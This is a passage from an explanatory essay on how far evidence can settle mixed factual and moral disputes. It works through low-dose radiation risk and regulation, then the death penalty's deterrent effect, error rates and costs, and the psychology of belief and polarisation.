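Large doses of radiation damage DNA and cause mutations and cancer. Whether a very small dose does any harm is a factual question and, like the question about Caesar's hairs, it has an answer even if nobody ever learns it. Nobody can rerun the summer of 1914, but a laboratory can repeat an experiment that exposes mice to radiation. In 1972 Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, described what it would take to find out whether very small doses do harm. His paper *Science and Trans-Science* uses the term "trans-scientific" for questions that people can put to science but that science can't answer, and its first example is the effect of very small doses on mice.

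### Eight billion mice

Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays, or about 30,000 millirems, doubles the rate at which mice produce new mutations. Suppose the response is linear, so that half the dose has half the effect. Then 150 millirems, which is 1/200 of the doubling dose, raises the mutation rate by 1/200, or half a per cent. Weinberg chose 150 because the bodies that set radiation standards had decided that about 170 millirems a year was acceptable for groups of the public. For comparison, the average American receives about 620 millirems a year from natural and human-made sources, and 3.5 on a flight from coast to coast, according to Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*

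To test the half per cent, geneticists would irradiate one parent mouse and look for offspring with a visible new trait, such as an unusual coat colour. They would also look for new traits in the offspring of unexposed mice. The Jackson Laboratory explains that the rate in the exposed group, corrected for the rate in the unexposed group, estimates what the radiation caused. But the two groups will differ a little by chance, so they have to be big enough for half a per cent to be distinguishable from that variation.

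Weinberg put the number at about 8 billion mice for 95% confidence and 195 million for 60%. He gave only the results, but a standard calculation reproduces them. Let n be the number of mice in each group, m the chance that an unexposed mouse has a new mutation, and d the proportional increase due to radiation. The exposed group should have n × m × d extra mutations. Counts of rare events vary by about their square root, so chance alone typically makes the two groups differ by about √(2nm). The extra mutations must be z times as large as that, where z depends on how much confidence the experimenter wants. Solving for n gives:

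n = 2z² / (m × d²)

Geneticists at Oak Ridge found about one new mutation per 19,000 unexposed mice in the seven traits they tracked. If the experimenter is looking only for an increase and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, z is 1.645. With d = 0.005, n is 4.1 billion mice per group, or 8.2 billion for the two groups. At 60% confidence, z is 0.253 and the total falls to 195 million.

The smaller experiment would be nearly worthless, because an experimenter working at 60% confidence would report an effect four times in ten even if the radiation did nothing. If radiation raised the rate by exactly half a per cent, even an experiment with 8 billion mice would detect it only half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 19 billion mice.

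The numbers are so large because d is squared, so halving the effect quadruples the number of mice needed. On the linear assumption, a dose 30 times larger would have an effect 30 times larger and need about 1/900 as many mice, or roughly 9 million. Weinberg considered such a dose, about 5,000 millirems, because a woman might receive that much over her child-bearing years. He estimated that the experiment would need about 10 million mice and warned that applying the result to people would still be difficult.

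Even a huge experiment couldn't show that a dose is harmless. If researchers found no difference at all between two groups of 4 billion mice, they could say that any effect was probably smaller than half a per cent, but not that it was zero. Weinberg complained that much of the public discussion of environmental hazards overlooked this.

The half per cent also depends on the linear assumption. Weinberg mentioned indirect evidence that the response to X-rays at very low doses is proportional to the square of the dose. In that case, 1/200 of the doubling dose would have 1/40,000 of the effect, and detecting it would take more than 300 trillion mice. He called this evidence suggestive rather than definitive, since it too relied on extrapolating from high doses.

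### One word for three kinds of question

Weinberg applied the term "trans-scientific" to many questions besides the one about mice, including some that science can't answer because the research would cost too much. Engineers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident from the failure rates of the parts, but they can't prove that they have thought of every way a reactor can fail. If the chance is one in ten million per reactor per year, measuring it directly would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to expect about one accident.

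Other questions are beyond science because their subjects vary too much. People differ from one another in ways that hydrogen atoms don't, so social scientists can predict average behavior better than individual behavior. During the Cuban missile crisis, however, President Kennedy had to estimate what Khrushchev in particular would do. Weinberg's final category was questions about what is valuable rather than what is true, such as whether pure or applied science should have priority.

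The physicist Harvey Brooks replied in a letter to the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*. He found the idea useful but thought that Weinberg had mixed up questions that the institutions of science inherently can't answer with questions they can't answer yet. This is a good objection. Kennedy's question, for example, couldn't be answered when he needed the answer, but Khrushchev settled it within two weeks by agreeing to withdraw the missiles.

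The mouse question has also become easier, because much of what made it unanswerable was the method of counting mutations. In 1972 geneticists could see a mutation only if it changed a trait they were watching, so they found few. By sequencing whole genomes, they can now find about 25 new mutations in every mouse. Putting m = 25 into the formula reduces the total from 8.2 billion mice to about 17,000. The real number would be higher, because most of those 25 are changes to a single letter of DNA, whereas radiation is more likely to cause deletions, which are rarer. Sequencing errors would also have to be almost exactly equal in the two groups.

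No improvement in method will show whether pure science deserves more money than applied science. Calling both this question and the question of radiation harm "trans-scientific" makes it easy to conclude that the harm is a matter of opinion too, and Weinberg came close to concluding this himself. He introduced trans-scientific questions as "questions of fact", but a few pages later he wrote that in trans-science "matters of opinion, not fact, are the issue".

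At the time, the scientists John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin were attacking the official radiation limits, and most nuclear scientists were defending them. Weinberg thought the argument would have been far more sensible if both sides had admitted that the question went beyond science. People could then have dealt with it first on "moral or aesthetic grounds". But a moral argument can't show whether 150 millirems causes mutations, though it can help people decide what to do while they don't know.

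Weinberg wanted scientists to settle whatever science could settle and to say where their knowledge ended. Formal hearings, in which opposing experts cross-examine each other, would deal with the remaining factual questions, and politics would deal with the choice of values. This advice depends on separating factual questions from choices of values, a distinction that his term "trans-scientific" blurs. It therefore seems better to keep the term for factual questions and to call a question about research priorities evaluative.

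The dispute over the 170-millirem standard ended without an answer. Engineers found they could build reactors that exposed neighbours to a hundredth of that dose or less, and regulators began to lower the standard. Weinberg thought this moved the question towards science, because emissions were now close to zero, where everyone agrees there is no danger. The lower dose did reduce the harm that anyone could reasonably fear, but by his own arithmetic it seems to have made any harm harder to detect, since an effect a hundred times smaller takes ten thousand times as many mice to detect.

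### Evidence from people

Regulators usually estimate the risk of cancer from radiation with the linear no-threshold model (LNT), in which the extra risk is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero, so no dose is completely safe. Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Their extra risk of dying of cancer is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays (10,000 millirems for X-rays and gamma rays). Below that level, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect. *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014* also treats the risk above 100 milligrays as well established and the shape of the curve below it as an open question.

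Cancer is so common that a small increase is hard to detect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates that 100 millirems a year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%, Pappas reports. By the same method as for the mice, detecting that difference at 95% confidence would take about 71,000 people in each group, all followed from birth to death. A single dose of 100 millirems would add roughly a seventieth as much risk, so detecting its effect would take 70² times as many people, or about 350 million in each group.

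Even a large enough study might not answer the question, because nobody assigns people to doses at random. Suppose smoking adds ten percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer. If 30% of the people far from a nuclear plant smoked and 33.5% of the people near it did, the difference in smoking alone would produce a 0.35-point gap in cancer deaths. Adding more people to the study would reduce the effect of chance but would not remove the difference in smoking.

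Nuclear workers are useful to study because their employers have measured their doses for decades. The largest study, INWORKS, follows about 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States. David Richardson and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2023 that deaths from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and similar tissues) rose by about 52% per gray of accumulated dose. Few workers had received anything near a gray, and for someone with 20 milligrays the increase would be about 1%. The link remained when the team looked only at doses under 100 milligrays, though the estimate was less precise. Leaving out lung cancer also made little difference to the link, which is some evidence that smoking wasn't responsible.

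The bomb survivors received their doses in an instant, while the workers received theirs over their careers. If cells could completely repair damage that arrives slowly, the workers should show no extra cancer. *Risk of cancer associated with low-dose radiation exposure* (Leuraud, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two groups and found similar increases in solid cancers per unit of dose.

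These findings make the linear model more plausible, but 100 milligrays is still more than 60 times Weinberg's 150 millirems, so a threshold could exist between the two. *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in July 2026, cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1,000 millirems. It also quotes the Commission staff's 2012 view that a threshold is unlikely. A threshold would exist only if DNA repair were totally effective at low doses or a single track of radiation could not do any damage. But the Commission accepts that DNA repair and other cell responses complicate a simple straight line, and that the margin of error at low doses includes no harm at all.

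Some researchers go further and argue that small doses are good for people, a view called hormesis. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* describes a report that residents of Misasa, a Japanese spa area with high levels of the radioactive gas radon, had unusually low death rates from cancer. Six years later, another report grouped the residents by the radon level in their houses and found no difference between the groups. Several studies have also found less cancer in places with high natural radiation, but these places are often at high altitude, where the air is cleaner.

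E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) reports a survey in which 3% of radiation protection experts thought the LNT model was accurate and 73% thought the evidence was inconclusive. An expert could give either answer and still want regulators to use the model.

Whether a very small dose of radiation does harm is therefore partly checkable. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle it, but most people on both sides accept studies of radiation workers as evidence, and those studies have narrowed the range of doses in which a threshold for harm could lie.

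### What to assume in the meantime

Regulators have to set limits before the evidence is complete. The Breakthrough Journal's *How to Regulate Radiation Exposure* says "there has to be some kind of model", even though measuring the risk of doses well below natural background is practically impossible. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission last rewrote its radiation standards, in 1991, it acknowledged that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. It adopted the linear no-threshold (LNT) model "as a policy matter" because there was no convincing evidence of a threshold. It could instead have required convincing evidence of harm. The studies didn't determine which side should bear the burden of proof, and some philosophers argue that scientists face similar choices in their own work.

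The Commission also requires plants, hospitals and laboratories to reduce doses below the legal limits as far as they reasonably can, a principle known as ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Commission to reconsider both LNT and ALARA. In the order, he described them as lacking a "sound scientific basis", according to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026).

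The Commission kept the linear model but proposed dropping ALARA. It found no scientific consensus on a threshold and no alternative model ready for use. It objected that under ALARA, plants had come to reduce doses whenever they could, with little regard for whether the reduction was worth the cost. Under the proposal, the public limit stays at 100 millirems a year above background. Operators wouldn't have to do anything further about doses under 25 millirems, and between 25 and 100 they could weigh the cost of a reduction against its benefit. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The Commission's rule could take effect in early 2027.

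Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, praised the Commission for reaffirming that cancer risk is proportional to dose, but he condemned the rule in the group's *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*. He and the Commission accept the same model but disagree about the rule. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Comment NRC ALARA review process* disputes the model, or at least asks the Commission to compare it with threshold and hormetic alternatives by a fixed date.

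Part of the argument over ALARA is about what plants will do without it. The Commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects no major changes at existing reactors. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, told Pappas that public doses are now well under 25 millirems a year and might not stay there without pressure from the regulator. Plants keep records, so if the rule takes effect, people can find out within a few years whether doses have risen, though it will be much harder to find out whether anyone has died as a result.

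The rest of the argument is about how much safety is worth. Zhang reports that the Commission gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost. A person-rem is 1,000 millirems to one person, or 100 millirems to each of ten people. The Commission estimates that someone who receives 100 millirems a year for 70 years, or 7 rem in all, runs an extra 0.35% risk of fatal cancer. That is about 1 in 2,000 per rem, so paying $5,200 to avoid each person-rem means paying about $10 million to prevent one death. If LNT overstates the risk by a factor of two, the cost is about $20 million. If there is a threshold and the doses are below it, the money prevents no deaths.

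Better evidence could show which of these prices is right, but not whether $10 million is too much to pay. American agencies also apply different standards. Richardson told Pappas that, on the linear model, a worker who received the legal maximum of 5,000 millirems every year of a career would raise their lifetime risk of cancer by 20 percentage points. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces, considers one extra death per 1,000 workers a significant risk.

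People can also disagree about which mistake would be worse. If regulators are too strict, they waste money and may hold back nuclear power, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission thinks holding it back could do society more harm than the radiation does. If they are too lax, a few more people get cancer, including neighbours of a plant who never agreed to the risk. Someone who cares most about cheap, clean electricity may accept a limit of 25 millirems a year, while someone who thinks a company has no right to impose even a tiny risk on its neighbours may insist on 3.

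## Whether murderers should be executed

Better data on radiation would change the estimated price of preventing a death, and so change some people's minds about the rules. It is less clear that data would change anyone's mind about capital punishment. Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995, and the US government executed him in 2001. Hardly anyone doubted his guilt. Bud Welch, whose daughter Julie died in the explosion, still campaigned against the execution, while other bereaved relatives asked to watch it.

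Few murder cases leave so little to find out, and most people who argue about the death penalty are arguing about a general policy. That makes it a mixed question, with at least three factual parts and three evaluative ones:

- Do executions prevent murders that long prison sentences would not?
- How many of the people on death row are innocent?
- How much more does a death sentence cost than life in prison?
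- Do some murderers deserve to die?
- Does a state have the right to kill a prisoner who is no longer a danger to anyone?
- How bad is it to execute an innocent person, compared with whatever good the death penalty does?

### Whether executions prevent murders

The economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated in 1975 that each American execution between 1933 and 1969 had prevented eight murders. Ten years later, Stephen Layson put the figure at about 18. *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (Radelet and Akers, 1996) recounts that the government's lawyer used Ehrlich's estimate to defend the death penalty before the Supreme Court, and that supporters kept citing both studies long after other researchers had criticised them. Some later studies found that executions save many lives, some that they increase murder, and some that they do neither.

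The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) reviewed the research since 1976, when the Supreme Court allowed executions to resume. It concluded that the studies were "not informative about whether capital punishment decreases, increases, or has no effect" on homicide, and recommended against using them to decide policy.

One reason is that none of the studies measured how severe the prison sentences for murder were. States without the death penalty imprison murderers, often for life, so the studies needed to estimate how many murders execution prevents beyond those that prison would prevent anyway. Suppose a state brings back the death penalty and lengthens its prison terms for murder in the same year, and murders then fall by 5%. If a study records only the executions, the whole fall will be attributed to them.

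A threat can deter only people who know about it, and most of the studies assumed that potential murderers know the real risk of execution. But even researchers disagree about how to calculate that risk, because states had executed only 15% of the people sentenced to death since 1976 and courts had overturned many of the other sentences. Different methods of calculation gave different results, and nobody had investigated what potential murderers think the risk is.

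Even with perfect data on sentences and beliefs, the murder rate that a state would have had under a different law is unobservable, as it is for the prison and abortion estimates. Charles Manski, who sat on the Council's committee, and John Pepper showed in 2013 how much this matters, using murder rates per 100,000 people from just before and just after executions became legal again:

| | 1975 | 1977 |
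|---|---|---|
| States with a death penalty in 1977 | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| States without one in 1977 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

In the states that brought back the death penalty, the murder rate fell by 0.6 per 100,000 people, which suggests that the death penalty saves lives. But in 1977 those states had 2.8 more murders per 100,000 people than the others, which suggests that it leads to more murders. The rate fell by 1.1 in the states without a death penalty, so by comparison the death penalty seems to have added 0.5 murders per 100,000 people. All three calculations are correct, but each relies on a different assumption about what would have happened under the other law, and we can't tell from the murder rates alone which assumption is true. When Manski and Pepper made only weak assumptions, they couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction.

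Stephen Oliphant (2022) used a newer method that compares a state that suspended executions with a weighted mix of other states, chosen to match its earlier murder rates. Oliphant found no sign that suspending executions led to more murders in states such as Illinois and Pennsylvania. This is some evidence against deterrence, but Pennsylvania had executed only three people in the four decades before its governor suspended executions in 2015, so potential murderers had little change to notice. The finding is weaker evidence about Texas, which has executed hundreds of people.

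As with small doses of radiation, finding no effect doesn't prove there is none. When Radelet and Akers surveyed 67 current and former presidents of American criminology societies, 83.6% said the death penalty doesn't lower the murder rate. In a 1991 Gallup poll, 41% of the public said the same. The criminologists may well be right, but if the Council is right about the studies, they had less evidence for their answer than their wide agreement suggests.

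### Innocent prisoners and the cost of a death sentence

It is easier to estimate how many innocent people American courts sentence to death, though nobody can count them directly. In 2014, Samuel Gross and colleagues studied 7,482 people sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004. By the end of that period, 117 of them, or 1.6%, had been exonerated. That figure understates the share who were innocent, because courts had reduced many of the others' sentences to life in prison, and lawyers and judges then took much less interest in whether they were guilty. Gross and colleagues used the exoneration rate among prisoners still facing execution to calculate that at least 4.1% would have been exonerated if everyone had remained at risk of execution. The true share of innocent people is probably higher, since some never manage to prove their innocence.

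The cost is the easiest of the three factual parts to check. State auditors in Kansas estimated in 2003 that a typical death penalty case cost $1.26 million, against $740,000 for a similar case in which prosecutors didn't seek death. Most of the extra money is spent on longer trials and appeals. In California, Judge Arthur Alarcón and Paula Mitchell estimated in 2011 that the state had spent $4 billion on capital punishment since 1978. It had executed 13 people, at about $308 million each. A supporter could accept these figures and propose fewer appeals, which would save money but also remove some of the checks that have uncovered wrongful convictions.

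### Desert and the right to kill

Immanuel Kant imagined the people of an island deciding to break up their society and scatter across the world. He wrote that before they leave, they must execute the last murderer in their prison, because the murderer deserves it. The execution wouldn't deter anyone on the island, since no one will be left there, and it wouldn't protect anyone if the islanders could leave the murderer behind.

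Many modern supporters agree. William Otis, a former federal prosecutor, told the Senate that Congress shouldn't override the "moral compass" of the 80% of Americans who had wanted McVeigh executed (Otis, 2007). He was appealing to a sense of justice that doesn't depend on whether executions deter murder. Radelet and Akers write that no empirical research can show whether the argument that murderers deserve to die is correct.

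Someone could also accept that McVeigh deserved to die and still deny that the government had any right to kill him. People who betray a friend may deserve to be miserable, but few of us want the government to make them miserable. An opponent of the death penalty therefore needs to persuade us of only one claim, either that murderers don't deserve to die or that the government has no right to execute them.

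Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued in 2005 that deterrence could make execution a duty. If each execution prevents many murders, they wrote, a government that refuses to execute is letting those victims die and can't excuse itself by saying it merely failed to act. Carol Steiker, in an article quoted in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, replied that execution is a distinctive wrong because it kills on purpose, and that one could oppose it "even if ...deterrence is proven". They disagree about whether preventing murders would create a duty to execute, so their dispute doesn't depend on whether Ehrlich's estimate of eight murders prevented per execution was correct.

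The risk of killing an innocent person combines a fact with a value more tightly. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, gives a formula from decision theory for how sure one must be before acting. Let p be the probability that a prisoner is guilty, a the badness of executing an innocent person, and b the badness of sparing a guilty one, who would stay in prison. Execution has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × a is less than p × b. Rearranging gives:

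p > a / (a + b)

Someone who thinks that executing an innocent person is 19 times as bad as sparing a guilty one must be more than 95% sure of guilt to support an execution. Someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad must be more than 99% sure. If 4.1% of people on death row are innocent, a randomly chosen prisoner there is 95.9% likely to be guilty, which meets the first person's threshold but not the second's. They can therefore agree on the error rate and still disagree about the policy. Ordinary people seem to think along these lines. Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, surveyed 500 people in northern California, and most said they would need more evidence to convict a defendant who could face execution. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who thinks that executing even a certainly guilty person is wrong.

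### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

These two people have what the American philosopher Charles Stevenson called a disagreement in attitude, in which one person favours something that another opposes and at least one of them wants the other to change. In *Ethics and Language* (1944), he distinguished this from disagreement in belief, in which people hold beliefs that can't both be true. In one of his examples, a mother doesn't want her son to play football because it's dangerous. The father agrees that it's dangerous but wants the boy to play anyway, so the parents disagree only in attitude.

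Most moral disputes involve disagreement in both belief and attitude, but Stevenson thought that a dispute ends when the two sides' attitudes agree. Suppose one legislator opposes the death penalty because he thinks it doesn't deter murder, while another thinks it does but costs too much. Both vote to abolish it, so they have no reason to keep arguing about the bill, even though they still disagree about deterrence. If they agreed about deterrence and cost but still wanted to vote differently, the argument would continue.

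Stevenson concluded that evidence can end a moral dispute only to the extent that people differ in attitude because they differ in belief. If a supporter wants executions only because he thinks they save lives, a convincing study that they save none should end the dispute. If the supporter and the opponent already agree on all the facts, Stevenson thought, reasoning can't resolve their dispute, and only another kind of persuasion, such as a moving speech, might bring them together. He didn't claim to know how many disputes are like that, and considered it a question for psychology. He also held that moral words mainly express attitudes, but one can accept his distinction between belief and attitude without accepting that. Whether the evaluative part of a dispute can be true or false is a further question.

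Welch's change of mind doesn't fit the scheme neatly. At first he wanted McVeigh dead. Months later he decided that McVeigh had bombed the building out of revenge and that executing him would also be revenge. He had learned nothing new about what McVeigh did or what an execution would achieve. He had come to see a likeness between the two acts, and that seems to be a reason, whether or not it is a good one. So people who agree on the facts may have more room to reason than Stevenson allowed.

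Robert Fogelin was nearly as pessimistic as Stevenson. In "The Logic of Deep Disagreements" (1985), he pointed out that people normally argue from shared commitments. Two jurors who disagree about whether to trust a witness both accept that a motive to lie makes a witness less reliable. In what Fogelin called a deep disagreement, people dispute the underlying commitments themselves. Both sides can be well informed, unbiased and consistent, yet neither can give a reason that the other has to accept. Fogelin's examples were abortion and racial quotas. Another seems to be the disagreement between someone who agrees with Kant about the island and someone who thinks that only a benefit can justify suffering.

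Andrew Lugg replied in 1986 that people who start without common ground can build it as they argue. They can set aside the disputed principle, look for something they both accept, and see how much of the dispute it resolves. Richard Feldman added in 2005 that if neither side can answer the other, both might reasonably suspend judgement, which would also resolve the dispute rationally. Lugg's reply seems more useful here, since a governor deciding whether to sign an execution warrant can't suspend judgement for long.

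What happened in Illinois supports Lugg. As a legislator, the Republican George Ryan had voted to bring back the death penalty. By the time he was governor, Illinois had executed 12 people since 1977 and released 13 from death row after finding that they had been wrongly convicted. In January 2000 he suspended executions. He already believed, as both Kant and Kant's opponents do, that the state mustn't execute people who haven't killed anyone, and the 13 cases showed that Illinois risked doing so. He didn't need to change his mind about whether murderers deserve to die. The two sides still disagreed as much as ever about desert, so this doesn't show that Fogelin was wrong about it. But two people can disagree deeply about one part of a mixed question and still settle what to do by resolving another part.

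### What supporters say when the facts change

Stevenson left it to psychologists to find out whether people's attitudes depend on their beliefs. Robert Abelson's *Beliefs Are Like Possessions* (1986) reports that Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross asked strong supporters of the death penalty whether they had one fundamental reason for their view. A vast majority said yes, deterrence. Ellsworth and Ross then asked the supporters whether they would still favor capital punishment if they saw completely clear evidence that it didn't deter, and over 90% said they would.

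Abelson cited a 1980 version of this survey. The abstract of Ellsworth and Ross's 1983 article doesn't contain the 90% figure, but it reports the same tendency, with respondents indicating that their attitude wouldn't change if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. The abstract also says that people tended to endorse every reason on their own side, which fits poorly with Abelson's description of supporters as having one fundamental reason.

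Abelson's figure of over 90% also looks high beside the national polls that Radelet and Akers report. In 1986, 70% of Americans told Gallup that they favoured the death penalty, and 51% said they would still favour it if new evidence proved that it didn't deter. In 1991 the figures were 76% and 52%. In both polls, about seven in ten supporters would have kept their view. Abelson's figure was for strong supporters, who may be harder to persuade than the average supporter. But they had just named deterrence as their main reason, so one might have expected them to be easier to persuade.

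Researchers have read these answers in opposite ways. Radelet and Akers conclude that belief in deterrence is a major reason people support the death penalty, because support drops so far without it. Ellsworth and Ross conclude that people don't reason their way to an opinion on the death penalty at all, and that the opinion may be an emotional reflection of how they see themselves. Both conclusions could be right about different people. In Ellsworth and Ross's survey, 82% of supporters and only 3.1% of opponents agreed that "we need capital punishment to show criminals that we really mean business". If people judged deterrence on the evidence alone, we would expect many more opponents to say that executions do frighten criminals but are wrong. The attitude often seems to come first and lead to the belief, although agreeing that "we need" capital punishment already partly expresses an attitude.

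People can also easily tell a pollster that evidence wouldn't change their minds when they don't expect to see that evidence. In 1976, Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar tested the effect of actual evidence by giving people in Massachusetts essays about capital punishment. Those who read about its failure to deter became less supportive, but people who believed strongly in retribution changed their views less. This is roughly what Stevenson would have predicted.

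People also respond to facts about the alternative. In the 1991 Gallup poll, support fell from 76% to 53% when the alternative was life in prison without parole. Radelet and Akers note that many people wrongly assume a murderer who isn't executed will soon be free. Even a firm opponent of execution might hesitate if that were true. Support peaked at 80% in 1994 and has since fallen a long way. A Gallup poll from October 2025, listed in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion*, found only a bare majority in favour.

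### Mixed evidence and polarisation

If attitudes shape beliefs, showing both sides the same evidence might not bring them closer together. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tested this in a 1979 experiment. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 24 who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it, all of whom thought the research was on their side. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared neighbouring states, and the other compared murder rates before and after a change in the law. For half the students, the comparison of states supported deterrence and the before-and-after comparison didn't. For the other half, the results were swapped.

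For each study, the students first read a card with the result and recorded how far it had changed their views. Then they read how the researchers had done the study and what critics had said about it, rated how convincing it was on a scale from −8 to 8, and again recorded any change in their views. On average, supporters rated the study that found deterrence at 1.4 and the other at −1.8, while opponents rated them at −2.1 and 0.1. The pattern was the same whichever method the study used. MacCoun reports that one supporter praised the "carefully selected group of states" when the comparison of states favoured deterrence, and another complained of "too many flaws in the picking of the states" when the same method gave the opposite result.

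By the end, supporters reported that they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents that they had moved 1.7 points further against it. Lord, Ross and Lepper concluded that mixed evidence increases disagreement. For decades afterwards, psychologists and political scientists cited the experiment to show that evidence can make disputes worse.

The result about ratings has held up much better than the result about polarisation. In the original study, the students estimated how far their own views had moved. Several later teams measured attitudes before and after instead, and the polarisation disappeared. MacCoun mentions one exception, a 1995 study about the Kennedy assassination. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao also found in 1996 that people reported moving apart just as often when they had only written an essay or discussed the subject, without seeing any research.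 So the evidence may not have caused even the change that people reported.

A simpler problem with the design was that every student saw both studies, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, fixed this by randomly assigning people to different amounts of evidence for and against the death penalty. In an appendix to the published version, Guess and Coppock (2020) first look only at the 118 people who, as in 1979, saw one study on each side. Analysing their answers by the 1979 method reproduces the original result, with supporters reporting that they had moved 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against. But comparing groups who saw different evidence shows that both supporters and opponents moved towards the evidence they had read. Two other experiments, including one on gun control with 2,122 Americans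 shortly after the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting, also found no backlash. These are averages, so a few people could still have moved away from the evidence. An earlier experiment had found that white Americans became more supportive of the death penalty on hearing that it falls disproportionately on black people, but *Revisiting white backlash* did not reproduce this effect in either of two new studies.

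People can respond sensibly to the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty thinks it 80% likely that executions deter murder, and an opponent thinks it 20% likely. Both read a study whose result would be twice as likely if executions deter as if they don't. By Bayes' rule, each should double their odds that executions deter. The supporter goes from 4:1 to 8:1, or 89%, and the opponent from 1:4 to 1:2, or 33%. Both now think deterrence more likely, but they are still 56 percentage points apart. If a second study provides equally strong evidence against deterrence, both return to their original estimates. Those estimates may be about right for each of them, given how the National Research Council described the research.

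### Beliefs as possessions

To explain why evidence so often fails to change minds, Abelson distinguished testable beliefs, which are about things in a person's immediate experience, from distal beliefs, which are about things a person experiences only remotely or can't verify by the senses. If you think a restaurant is excellent, you will eat there, and you will change your mind if the meal is bad. But you can't learn from your daily life whether prisons are dangerously overcrowded or big oil companies exploit their customers, and you will rarely have occasion to act on what you believe about them. For nearly everyone, beliefs about whether executions deter murder are also distal.

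Distal beliefs don't help us get around in the world. Abelson suggested that people instead treat them like possessions. We speak of having, holding, inheriting, cherishing and abandoning a belief. People show their beliefs to friends who will admire them, and they take criticism of a belief as criticism of their taste. They avoid replacing a major belief because the new one, like new furniture, might not go with the rest. They also borrow opinions for the length of a conversation or a survey and then forget them. Abelson proposed that a belief becomes a real possession when somebody has declared it in public, suffered for it, explained it or defended it.

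An experiment supports some of this. Researchers told people that the subject of a biography had later joined the Peace Corps, and asked half of them to explain why from the details of the person's life. They then revealed that they had made up the Peace Corps detail. The people who had given an explanation were much more inclined to think that the person really would join. Abelson took this to show that explaining a belief makes it your own. The researchers explained the result more simply. They said that people keep the explanation after the original evidence is gone, and that it still seems to support the conclusion. Abelson acknowledged that it would be hard to design an experiment to distinguish these accounts, and he offered some of his other proposals without any data.

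Abelson's theory has lost some of its support since 1986, because the Stanford experiment and the 90% figure, which he used as evidence that arguments rarely persuade people, both look weaker now. His category of distal beliefs also mixes beliefs that can be checked with beliefs that can't. Prison overcrowding is remote from most people, but an inspector can count beds and prisoners. An inspector couldn't check Abelson's own example of a belief that experience can't correct, which is that one should never eat from plates that aren't kosher. When someone else can check a distal belief, whether it gets corrected depends on whether the believer hears about the check and trusts it.

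The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen makes a related argument that "belief" covers more than one state of mind. Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, compares the belief that Margaret Thatcher is alive, held by someone who missed the news of her death in 2013, with a devout Christian's belief that Jesus is alive. A factual belief guides behavior in every setting, serves as a basis for other conclusions and tends to disappear when evidence contradicts it. Van Leeuwen calls the other attitude religious credence, and it generally lacks these features. People elaborate on it freely, feel that they ought to hold it, and may give it up when a trusted leader disgraces himself. In a study of people leaving cults, a conflict of values set off the final stage of doubt in 71% of cases. Anthropologists found that the Vezo of Madagascar treated dead ancestors as powerful when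 building tombs or interpreting dreams, but in other contexts spoke of death as the complete end of a person.

Critics have questioned whether this needs two kinds of belief. Maarten Boudry and Jerry Coyne pointed out in 2016 that religious people do act on their beliefs even when the consequences are grave, as when parents refuse medical treatment for a sick child. Neil Levy argued in 2017 that ordinary factual beliefs also come and go with the setting, so this can't distinguish a separate attitude. Van Leeuwen allows for mixed cases, which makes the theory more plausible but harder to refute.

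*Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind* (Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, 2025) reports three studies that tested whether ordinary people draw the distinction. In one example, Jane and Jack both believe that a Republican will win the next election. Jane has studied the research, while Jack's belief shows his friends whose side he is on. The 1,843 American adults in the studies treated these as different kinds of believing, even when the content of the belief and the believer's certainty were the same. They were more willing to put a probability on a belief like Jane's and to use the word "think" for it. For a belief like Jack's, they preferred "believe" and found it more natural that he had simply decided to hold it. This is good evidence about how people understand each other. It is only indirect evidence that two kinds of belief exist, as Vesga and colleagues say, because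 people could share a useful but mistaken theory of how minds work.

Many people may believe in deterrence the way Jack believes in a Republican victory, which would explain why most supporters in Gallup's polls said they would still favor the death penalty if it didn't deter murder. A simpler explanation, which requires no special kind of belief, is that some supporters agree with Kant about the island, so learning that executions don't deter murder would give them no reason to change sides.

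## Whether a moral claim can be true

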